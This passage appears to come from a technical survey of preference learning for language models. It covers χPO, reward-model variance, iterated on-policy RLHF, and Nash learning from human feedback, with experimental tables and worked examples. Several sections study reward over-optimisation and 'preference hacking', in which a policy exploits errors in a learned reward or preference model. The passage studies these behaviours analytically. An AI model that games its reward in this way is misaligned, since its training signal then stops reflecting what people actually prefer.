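Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(F*/n), where n is the number of comparisons and F* is the value of F for that policy. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. The χPO theorem assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and that the language model can represent the optimal policy. It doesn't guarantee that χPO will find B, the excellent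 response that the data never included.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. But χPO degrades much less when the developer trains for too long or sets λ too low. Some of this advantage is expected, because the same λ gives a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO.

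### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model with no errors can still be a poor guide for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how quickly the true reward rises during reinforcement learning. The algorithm raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average, and raises it more when the difference is larger. If the responses the policy usually writes score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, their probabilities change slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

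How quickly reinforcement learning raises the average reward depends on how much the scores vary across the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. A reward model that ranks responses correctly, which is enough for best-of-n sampling, can therefore still leave reinforcement learning very slow if its scores are close together.

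In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on comparisons from UltraFeedback, the initial policy, or a mixture of the two. They made another reward model by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
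|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. This lead does not last, because with longer training on a learned model the true reward levels off sooner and can fall. Policies trained on more accurate models tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence.

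After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. Averaging variance with accuracy on both kinds of response gave 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. In the third row of the table, training on UltraFeedback alone gave high accuracy on that dataset but the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues report that such models worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation.

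High variance also doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model being trained, so a developer cannot determine which one to use from a benchmark that ranks reward models on a fixed set of responses.

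## Does collecting new comparisons from the current policy solve the problem?

When a policy's responses have moved away from the ones people compared, developers can collect new comparisons. They sample pairs of responses from the current policy, have annotators choose between them, refit the reward model, train the policy on the new scores, and repeat. Researchers call this loop iterated RLHF and its comparisons on-policy.

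Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons from the current policy in 2017, while their agents were still training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the method's use with language models to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who used it in 2022 to get more data on high-scoring responses. Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting new batches of comparisons as the model improved.

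### Why each round can improve the next

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why the loop should work. They study a simple version in which the policy writes pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits the policy to the new batch, always using the original reference policy in its formula. They assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the family of policies being trained contains the optimal policy, which they call the target.

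Their measure of coverage, C, compares how much the features of responses vary under the target policy and under the sampling policy, in the direction where the sampling policy does worst. If the target varies 100 times as much in some direction, C is 100, and a comparison carries little information about that direction. Write d for the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's, and C(d) for the worst coverage at that distance. After a batch of n comparisons, the new distance satisfies, apart from logarithms,

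d_new² ≤ constant · C(d_old) / n.

If the batch size n is large enough to bring the policy closer to the target, C falls, and the next batch of the same size gives a smaller error. The policy's distance from the target shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor that depends on n but not on the initial coverage.

A method that sees only comparisons from the initial policy never gets this benefit. If the initial distance is D and the developer wants to reach a distance of ε, the numbers of comparisons needed are roughly:

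- offline, in the worst case: at least C(D)/ε²
- on-policy: the larger of D²/ε² and C(D) · log(D/ε)

C(D) can be as large as about e^D. For D = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, offline learning requires 2.2 million comparisons and on-policy learning requires 100,000. Both figures depend on C(D) because the first on-policy batch must also come from the initial policy. If that policy almost never produces the responses that matter, the loop starts slowly or not at all. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to cover all the features well. In theory, two rounds are then enough, no matter how poor the initial coverage is.

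The inequality for reward shift from Tang and colleagues supports a similar argument without DPO. Its factor F, the sum of π(y)²/μ(y), returns to 1 whenever the developer collects all the training data again from the current policy. If the developer instead pools k equal batches, one of them sampled from the current policy, μ(y) is at least π(y)/k for every response, so F is at most k. With four batches, √F is at most 2, so the error bound at most doubles for a given error on the data, while the reward model learns from four times as many comparisons as the new batch alone would provide.

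### Fresh responses and fresh labels

Kim and colleagues tested the loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an existing reward model as the annotator. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, the original model had a length-corrected win rate of 32.0%. Three passes of DPO through a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. They also ran a summarisation test with a smaller model and averaged the results over five runs. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data stopped improving early and then got worse.

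The loop does better in these experiments partly because it gets more labels. The offline runs reused the same pairs, and Gao and colleagues had already found that new comparisons help a reward model much more than repeated passes over old ones. The annotator, like Gao and colleagues' gold model, gave each response a single score, so its preferences could not form cycles.

Earlier work often used "online" in a weaker sense. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call a method online if it trains on new responses from the current policy, even if the reward model that scores them learned from old comparisons. They prove that DPO needs data that cover every policy it might produce, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs data that cover only policies within some KL distance of the reference. DPO trains only on the recorded responses, so it can make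 an unrecorded response much more likely without increasing its loss. Reinforcement learning measures KL divergence on the policy's own responses, so it penalizes such a change.

Yunhao Tang and colleagues compared online and offline methods in 2024 and repeatedly found the online ones better. According to Song and colleagues' summary, Tang's team tested several other explanations and concluded that sampling from the current policy is indispensable. Song and colleagues also improved DPO by adding a KL penalty measured on new, unlabelled responses. Such responses can be enough to keep a policy near its reference, but finding out that the reward model has overrated one of them requires new labels.

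### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf and colleagues repeated the whole loop four times, including the labelling. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences in every version that restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model. This held even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, so more data alone does not explain the improvement. Pooling all the rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the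 latest one, although combining them worked better when the reward models were larger.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from. If training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy kept the behavior it had learned from the previous reward model's errors, and its responses became less varied. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Restarting from the original model avoided this but also discarded any useful training the policy had received.

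For most versions, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The gains are good evidence that new comparisons can correct a small reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. They are weaker evidence about misspecification, because the annotator's preferences came from one score.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get the same effect from existing labels. When the reward model is misspecified, its best fit to the initial policy's responses generally differs from its best fit to the current policy's responses, which is the fit that training requires.

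Their method multiplies the loss on each pair by

[π(y) · π(y')] / [μ(y) · μ(y')],

where π is the current policy and μ is the initial policy that wrote the pair. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times. With enough data, the weighted fit matches the one that new comparisons from π would give. It cannot help with responses that the old data never included, and a few enormous weights can dominate the fit.

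In an example with a two-dimensional response and a tiny reward network, three rounds of this reweighting brought the policy close to the best possible one, while ordinary training stalled. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy after each stage. The table shows results from a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter model and a larger reward model as judge.

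| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with some training state reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained. Each row comes from a single run, so the remaining 1.1 points could be chance. The reweighting was also very mild, because the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them from varying too much. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The full method consistently beat PPO, including by 73.6% to 62.9% on average over three runs of a similar test. But these results support training in stages with a moving reference much more than they support reweighting.

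### Reward models from the same family

A developer who skips the loop and downloads a reward model faces an extreme version of the mismatch. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and 60.3 when trained instead with DPO on similar preferences. Reward models from the Tulu line that had learned from similar prompts brought the policy to about the same level as DPO, although their accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%.

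Results were much worse when the reward model had a different starting point or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. The different starting points included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3, so sharing a base model did not prevent the worse results.

The mismatch mattered much less when reward models were used only to pick the best of 16 finished responses. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses picked. The responses in that test are fixed, whereas PPO keeps changing the responses that the reward model scores.

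Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This tendency might contribute to the family effect, but the experiment does not establish that. They recommend applying a good reward model's recipe to one's own policy instead of copying the finished model. For iterated RLHF, this suggests starting each new reward model from the policy's own lineage as well as collecting new comparisons.

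### A ranking that chases the policy

If no single score can fit the preferences, collecting new comparisons from the current policy cannot change that. In iterated RLHF, each round's policy also generates the responses to be compared, so the next round's scores depend on that policy's distribution of responses.

In the two-thirds cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the reference policy produces all three equally often and the KL weight is λ = 0.2. The first comparisons are between responses from another model, which writes C 80% of the time. Each later round uses only comparisons between responses from the latest policy. The results below assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

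| Round | Most common response in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, 80% | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | B 91%, C 8%, A 1% |
| 2 | B, 91% | 0.52 | 0 | −0.68 | A 93%, B 7%, C under 1% |
| 3 | A, 93% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.55 | C 94%, A 6%, B under 1% |

In round 4, C is the most common response again, B ranks first, and the sequence repeats. Each time, training moves the policy to the response that beats its most common one, and the new comparisons then show which response beats that.

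A developer who tests each policy against its predecessor would see steady progress. The first policy beats the model that wrote the original data 61% of the time, and the second and third each beat the previous policy 63% of the time. But the third policy beats the original model only 49% of the time.

Scores from different rounds are also not comparable. A scores 1.20 above C in round 2 and 0.55 below it in round 3, although 67% of people prefer C to A throughout. Adding a constant to every score in a round would not make the two rounds agree, because the gap between A and C has changed. A chart of average reward across rounds therefore reflects changes in the reward model as well as in the policy. Developers who want comparable scores could reverse the weighting from Ackermann and colleagues so that every round's data represents the same mix of responses, but the scores would then be less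 accurate for the current policy.

The loop can settle even when the reward model is misspecified. In the earlier 55%, 90%, 60% example, equal sampling puts B first although 55% of people prefer A to B. With λ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the first round of training raises B to 95% and almost eliminates C. The next comparisons are nearly all between A and B, so the new scores put A ahead by 0.20, which is the correct gap. The policy then settles at 88% A and 12% B. The new comparisons correct the ranking, which more data from the original mix would not have done.

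### When the loop settles

For the cycle, whether the loop settles depends on the KL penalty. Suppose the shares of A, B and C are all close to one third. To a first approximation, a response's fitted score is then two thirds of the difference between two shares, that of the response it usually beats minus that of the response that usually beats it. Training changes the response's own share by its score divided by 3λ. Together, these steps multiply the policy's distance from equal shares by

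2 / (3√3 · λ), or about 0.385/λ.

If λ is above 0.385, the distance shrinks each round. At λ = 1, starting from the same lopsided data, every share is within 2.5 percentage points of one third after three rounds. If λ is below 0.385, small departures grow, and the policy keeps moving as it does in the table.

This calculation uses the original reference policy in every round. If the reference moves to the latest policy after each round, the multiplier becomes √(1 + (0.385/λ)²). This is above 1 for every λ, so a stronger penalty slows the movement but doesn't stop it.

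Updating the reference each round causes problems even when one score fits the preferences perfectly. Kim and colleagues point out that each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/λ) again, so K rounds have the same effect as one round with a weight of λ/K. In the sky example, two rounds at λ = 1 would raise the probability of the clearest answer to 66%, and ten rounds would raise it above 99.9%. In their chat experiment, a method with a moving reference peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already applied in earlier rounds was still improving at the end, when it reached 44.1%.

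Ackermann and colleagues obtained their gains by moving the reference over only two or three stages, so their results do not contradict this. Moving the reference also keeps the sampling distribution matched to the reference policy, and the distortion bound of Oko and colleagues is smallest when the two match. Developers can reasonably move the reference a few times, but not indefinitely.

Wolf and colleagues relate the general question to performative prediction, the study of models that influence the data they later learn from. They call a reward model performatively stable if training a policy on it, collecting comparisons from that policy and refitting would give the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a model if the loss meets certain conditions and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. PPO generally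 violates the condition on the policy's responses, because a slight change in the scores can lead to a very different best policy. In the three-response example, λ controls how much the best policy changes.

A stable reward model can still be inaccurate. At λ = 1, the loop settles on equal scores for A, B and C, which predict a tie for every pair.

### The cost of labels and the loss of variety

Every round needs new labels. The summarisation and chat experiments by Ackermann and colleagues each used 278,496 labelled pairs. At one pair a minute, people would need about 4,600 hours to label a round of that size. Wolf and colleagues used much smaller rounds and no human annotators, but four rounds still took about 35 hours per run on one high-end processor, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model.

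Labels from AI judges are much cheaper than labels from people. But Kim and colleagues note that the policy then converges to the judge's preferences, and that repeated training on one judge can lead to overfitting. Collecting new comparisons from the judge brings the reward model into agreement with it, but doesn't correct any differences between the judge's preferences and people's.

As a policy improves, its responses also tend to become more alike, so comparisons between them carry less information. After round 3 in the table, 88% of pairs would compare C with itself, and only about one pair in 4,400 would compare A with B. The trace assumes unlimited data, but with 1,000 comparisons per round the developers would probably never see A compared with B. They would have little warning if the policy later moved back towards A or B.

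Keeping the old comparisons is the simplest protection. It preserves evidence about responses that the policy no longer writes, and it can slow the policy's shifts from one favored response to another. If the developers pool equal amounts of data from the first two rounds in the table, B stays first in round 2, with 92% of the policy's responses, instead of being replaced by A. However, the scores still rank B above A even though the majority prefers A, and pooling doesn't remove the preference cycle.

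## Do pairwise preference models and Nash equilibria avoid these limits?

A score ranks responses, so it cannot represent a preference cycle. Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback, which trains without a score. It starts with a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses together and outputs P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. The model's outputs for different pairs don't have to match a single ranking, so it can give 67% for A over B, for B over C and for C over A.

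A table of pairwise probabilities does not single out a best response, so training also needs a new objective. Write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that a response from policy π beats one from policy π'. The method looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

π_N = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

This defines a game in which two policies compete to win comparisons. When both players use π_N, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Because both players have the same options, neither can guarantee itself more than an even chance of winning. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees an even chance. No other policy beats π_N more than half the time.

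In the two-thirds cycle, the Nash policy produces A, B and C each a third of the time. In the earlier population, adding two paraphrases of B changed which response the fitted scores ranked first. The Nash policy for that population always produces A, with or without the paraphrases, because 60% of people prefer A to each alternative.

With a KL penalty, each player pays λ times its divergence from π_ref, and Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give an equation for it that amounts to

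π_N(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_N)/λ) / Z.

This policy has the same form as the reward-tilted reference, but the response's win rate against the policy itself replaces the score. Win rates cannot exceed 1, so the unbounded rewards that cause catastrophic Goodhart cannot arise.

### What the annotators saw

Fitting a preference model to unlimited data means minimising

−Σ μ(y) μ(y') P(y ≻ y') log P̂(y ≻ y'),

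where P̂ is the model's prediction. If the network can give every pair its own output, each pair's loss is smallest when P̂ equals the true probability. The sampling distribution μ determines how much each pair counts, but there is nothing to trade off, because a better fit on one pair costs nothing on another. The ideal preference model is therefore the same for every μ that covers all the responses, whereas fitted scores change with μ whenever the Bradley-Terry formula fails.

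With real data, a preference model's estimate for one pair can depend on which other pairs were sampled. Two responses that each make up 1% of the draws appear together in only one comparison in 5,000, so the network has to estimate the preference between them from similar pairs it has seen. A reward model can compare two such responses through their results against common ones, which is an advantage when the Bradley-Terry formula is roughly right. Even so, Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to depend much less on the sampling distribution than a reward model does.

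They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. On a test set of high-confidence comparisons, the preference model's accuracy peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for the reward model. Being able to represent any pattern of preferences therefore improved accuracy by about two percentage points on this test. They also expect that developers can keep a preference model and add to it across rounds of data collection, because the probabilities it estimates do not depend on the policy.

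### Three groups and a sudden switch

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy also reflects disagreement better. In their example, each of three groups has one firm opinion and is otherwise indifferent. Group 1 always picks B over A, group 2 always picks A over C, and group 3 always picks C over B. Their shares of the population are 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2, which gives

- B over A: 2/3 − ε/2
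- A over C: 2/3 + ε/4
- C over B: 2/3 + ε/4.

In a three-way cycle, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the winner's preference probability minus one half. The margins are 1/6 − ε/2 for B over A and 1/6 + ε/4 for each of the other two pairs. Dividing each margin by their sum, 1/2, gives A and B a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and C a probability of 1/3 − ε.

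A reward model trained on equally common responses ranks them by average win rate, which is 1/2 + ε/4 for A, 1/2 − ε/4 for B and 1/2 for C. An unconstrained policy that maximizes this reward always produces A when ε is positive and B when ε is negative.

| ε | Share of group 1 | Average win rates (A, B, C) | Policy trained on scores | Nash policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 29.3% | 51%, 49%, 50% | always A | 35.3%, 35.3%, 29.3% |
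| 0 | 33.3% | 50%, 50%, 50% | any mixture | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| −0.04 | 37.3% | 49%, 51%, 50% | always B | 31.3%, 31.3%, 37.3% |

The sudden switch happens only without a KL penalty. At λ = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, training on the fitted scores gives A, B and C probabilities of about 47%, 21% and 32% in the first row, and these probabilities also change smoothly with ε.

The Nash policy can switch suddenly too. With only two responses, it always produces the first if 51% of people prefer it, and always produces the second if that figure falls to 49%. The Nash policy also represents groups strangely. As group 1 grows from 29.3% to 37.3% of the population, B becomes less common, even though group 1's only opinion is that B is better than A. The extra votes against A help C most, because A is the only response that beats C.

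Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, the Nash policy mixes responses if and only if no single response beats every other by majority, and that any mix includes at least three responses. They also show that such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses n grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly like 1/√n under the same ranking models for which they proved that cycles become almost certain. They conclude that the Nash method can preserve minority preferences without any added mechanism. But the rarity result, like the theorem about cycles, concerns small panels. In a large population where one response beats each of the others 51% to 49%, an unpenalised Nash policy always chooses that response, so it does not reflect the preferences of the 49%.

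### Highest score or highest win rate

The two objectives can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with scores of 0 for A, log 9 for B and log 2 for C, so people choose B over A 90% of the time, C over A 67% of the time and B over C 82% of the time. B is best by either objective when the policy is unconstrained, but the objectives conflict if the policy has to produce A exactly twice as often as B.

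It can then mix A and B in the ratio 2 to 1, for an average score of (log 9)/3 = 0.73, or it can always produce C, for a score of log 2 = 0.69. The mixture has the higher score, but C beats it in

2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 2/11 = 50/99

of comparisons, or 50.5%. B's large lead in score adds little to its win rate, because the logistic curve has already started to level off. Such a constraint can arise in practice when a strong KL penalty holds the ratio of A to B close to its value under the reference policy.

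If the scores measure how much people value the responses, the mixture gives them more value on average, and someone who cares about average utility should choose it. Munos and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that maximising scores here conflicts with any reasonable notion of optimising for preferences. Even with a perfectly fitted reward model, a developer has to decide between the two goals.

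### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

Game theorists have many methods for solving such games, but most guarantee only that the average of all the policies seen during training approaches the equilibrium. For language models, that would mean storing many large networks. Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD (for mirror descent), whose latest policy approaches the equilibrium. Each update has two steps, with a step size η:

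1. Form an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηλ) · π_ref(y)^(ηλ).
2. Raise the probability of responses that beat this opponent: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The proof tracks the divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy, and shows that

KL(π_N ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηλ) · KL(π_N ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The only other term that could have increased the right side is the amount by which the opponent beats π_N in the penalised game, which is never positive because no policy beats π_N there. With step sizes of 2/(λ(t + 2)), the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)).

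At λ = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. At λ = 0.008, the value used in the experiments below, the bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates, which guarantees very little. The theorem also assumes exact preferences and a separate adjustable probability for every response.

The two-thirds cycle shows that a developer who replaces the reward model with a preference model also has to take small steps and keep the pull towards the reference to stop the policy from cycling. In the earlier loop at λ = 0.2, each round of retraining on new scores multiplied small departures from equal shares by about 1.9. Near a tie, one point of score changes a win rate by about a quarter, so the equivalent penalty weight on win rates is 0.05. If the developer has a perfect preference model but moves straight to the best penalised reply to the current policy, departures still grow by a factor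 of 1.9 per round. Nash-MD with η = 1 instead multiplies them by about 0.95, so the policy settles at one third each. Without the penalty, the factor for Nash-MD is slightly above 1 and the policy spirals outwards.

### The summarisation test

For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximation. The current policy writes one summary. Its opponent writes another, choosing each token from a blend of the current and reference policies' predictions. The policy's reward is the preference model's probability that its summary wins, minus the KL penalty. In this version, the developer sets the reference policy's share of the blend directly. At 0% the policy plays against itself, and at 100% it plays against a fixed opponent, the fine-tuned model it started from.

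All the policies trained for 10,000 steps on Reddit posts. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each matchup, which gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points.

| Reference's share of the opponent | Wins against RLHF | Wins against the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 25% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
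| 37.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 75% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 100% (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The 59.8% is the best result among 12 Nash variants, and the dip at 25% suggests that differences of a few points between neighbouring settings mean little. The decline towards the bottom of the table is much larger. RLHF beat the initial model 99.0% of the time, so nearly every method does very well against that weak opponent, and only the direct matchups show which methods are better.

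The policy trained against a fixed opponent seems to have optimised its objective badly. That objective was its win rate over the initial model according to the preference model, less the KL penalty. Its win rate was 93.3%, while the variant with a 12.5% share reached 98.6%. Once a policy wins almost every comparison with a weak opponent, the outcomes give it little to learn from. This explanation is simpler than that of Munos and colleagues, who suggest that the policy engaged in "preference hacking", exploiting quirks of the preference model. A policy that had overfitted to its objective should have scored higher on it than the variant did.

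They also say their results are not a fair comparison of the Nash method and RLHF, because the two relied on different learned models whose relative quality is unknown, and neither method was tuned thoroughly. Win rates also depend on the judge, and an equilibrium is unbeatable only under the preference model that defines the game. The variant that beat RLHF 59.8% of the time according to PaLM 2 beat it 76.9% of the time according to the preference model used in training, with the KL terms included.

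### A bound on lost utility

The Nash method's strongest theoretical advantage is a guarantee on average utility, and RLHF has no comparable one. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Nash method's distortion is at most K, or roughly β/2 when β is large, for every population, reference policy, KL limit and sampling distribution.

The proof starts from the linear bound introduced earlier,

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(x) − s · U(y), where s = σ(β) − ½.

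Let π_N be the Nash policy within the KL limit and π_best the policy with the highest average utility within the same limit. Since π_best is one of the opponents that π_N has to withstand, π_N wins at least half of their comparisons. Averaging the bound over x from π_N and y from π_best gives

0 ≤ P(π_N ≻ π_best) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(π_N) − s · U(π_best),

so U(π_best)/U(π_N) is at most β/(4s), which is K. The sampling distribution never appears. The argument uses no special property of KL divergence either, and it works equally well for a χ² limit. Gölz and colleagues extend it to the penalised version, whose policy they compare with every policy at least as close to the reference.

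In the earlier example, RLHF moved the policy to b even though a's average utility was 6.5 times b's. The Nash policy picks a, because most people choose a over b in a direct comparison. But the preference model has to learn this from data, and direct comparisons of a and b were so rare in that example that collecting 30 of them would take about 330,000 comparisons in total. The finite-data version of the theorem accounts for this with an error term that depends on the square of the rarest response's probability.

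Despite this guarantee, the Nash policy always produces A in the population where 70% mildly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, just as RLHF does. Oko and colleagues also show that when the sampling distribution matches the reference policy, a clipped version of RLHF has distortion of order β too, so the Nash method's proven advantage is much smaller in that case.

### What can go wrong with the game

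A natural requirement is that a method choose the response that beats every other by majority, if there is one. Otherwise, it should choose from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies which games without a KL penalty meet these standards. It allows the payoff to be any function Ψ of the true preference probability, which covers both deliberate choices, such as log-odds, and the errors of a learned preference model.

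The first standard is easy to meet. It requires only that the payoff for a majority win be at least as high as for a tie, and that the payoff for a majority loss be lower than for a tie. A preference model can get every percentage between different responses wrong and still lead to the right choice, provided it picks the correct majority in each pair and gives each response 50% against itself. Errors are most likely to reverse a majority when it is narrow.

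The Smith set also requires that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) equal 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, if Ψ is continuous at 1/2. For a learned model, this means P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) must add up to 1. True preferences satisfy this automatically, but a network that reads two texts in sequence may not, because its output can depend on which text comes first. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one from Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee it.

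In an example adapted from their proof, responses A, B and C form a cycle, and all three narrowly beat D. Suppose the preference model outputs 60% for each winner within the cycle but 20% instead of 40% for each loser. Against D, it correctly gives the others 55% and D 45%. If the second player mixes A, B and C evenly, choosing any of those three gives the first player an average payoff of (50% + 60% + 20%)/3, or 43%, while choosing D gives 45%. The first player's equilibrium strategy is therefore to produce D every time, although D loses to every other response. Developers can prevent this by running the model on both orders of each pair and averaging the results, which doubles the computation.

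A developer might want a policy to produce responses in proportion to their support, so that if 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, the policy produces it 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth, learnable payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

When the game does produce mixing, two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. That can be a benefit when the request is for a poem or a range of opinions, but for a question about eligibility or medical treatment, a developer may prefer a fixed answer even if a majority would have chosen another.

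### Two numbers per response

Reading pairs together is also expensive. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, or 240 if the model reads both orders, while a reward model reads each response once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, keep the lower cost by turning each response into a short list of numbers and computing preferences from the lists. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds that people prefer i to j are

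aᵢ · bⱼ − bᵢ · aⱼ.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. The formula becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, the Bradley-Terry model, when every b equals 1, but it can represent cycles when the b values vary. Each response's two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a plane. If three arrows of length about 0.89 are spaced 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next with log-odds of log 2, which reproduces the two-thirds cycle exactly. Giving each response a longer list of numbers adds more terms of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough lists can match any table of log-odds.

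They tested this general preference model on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, in which, for example, honesty counts for more than truthfulness, truthfulness for more than helpfulness, and helpfulness for more than honesty. It predicted 100% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry reward models. The researchers describe the reward models as little better than random guessing, though the most any score could achieve was about 67%, because any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. The test shows that the model can learn cycles when they exist, but it is not evidence that people have them, since the researchers constructed the cycles.

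On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one, where accuracy on reasoning fell slightly. The improved figures use the list length that scored best on RewardBench itself, though lists of two numbers already reached 80.3% and 91.4%.

### Gains after training

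Zhang and colleagues tested whether better predictions lead to better policies by using both kinds of model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two self-play methods, SPPO and their own GPO. Both methods repeatedly raise the probability of responses that do well against the current policy. SPPO normally uses win probabilities as payoffs, while GPO uses log-odds, one of the payoffs that pass Shi and colleagues' Smith set test. Each comparison keeps the training loop the same, so the results isolate the effect of replacing the score. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

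| Base size and method | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, general model | Length-corrected, Bradley-Terry | Length-corrected, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
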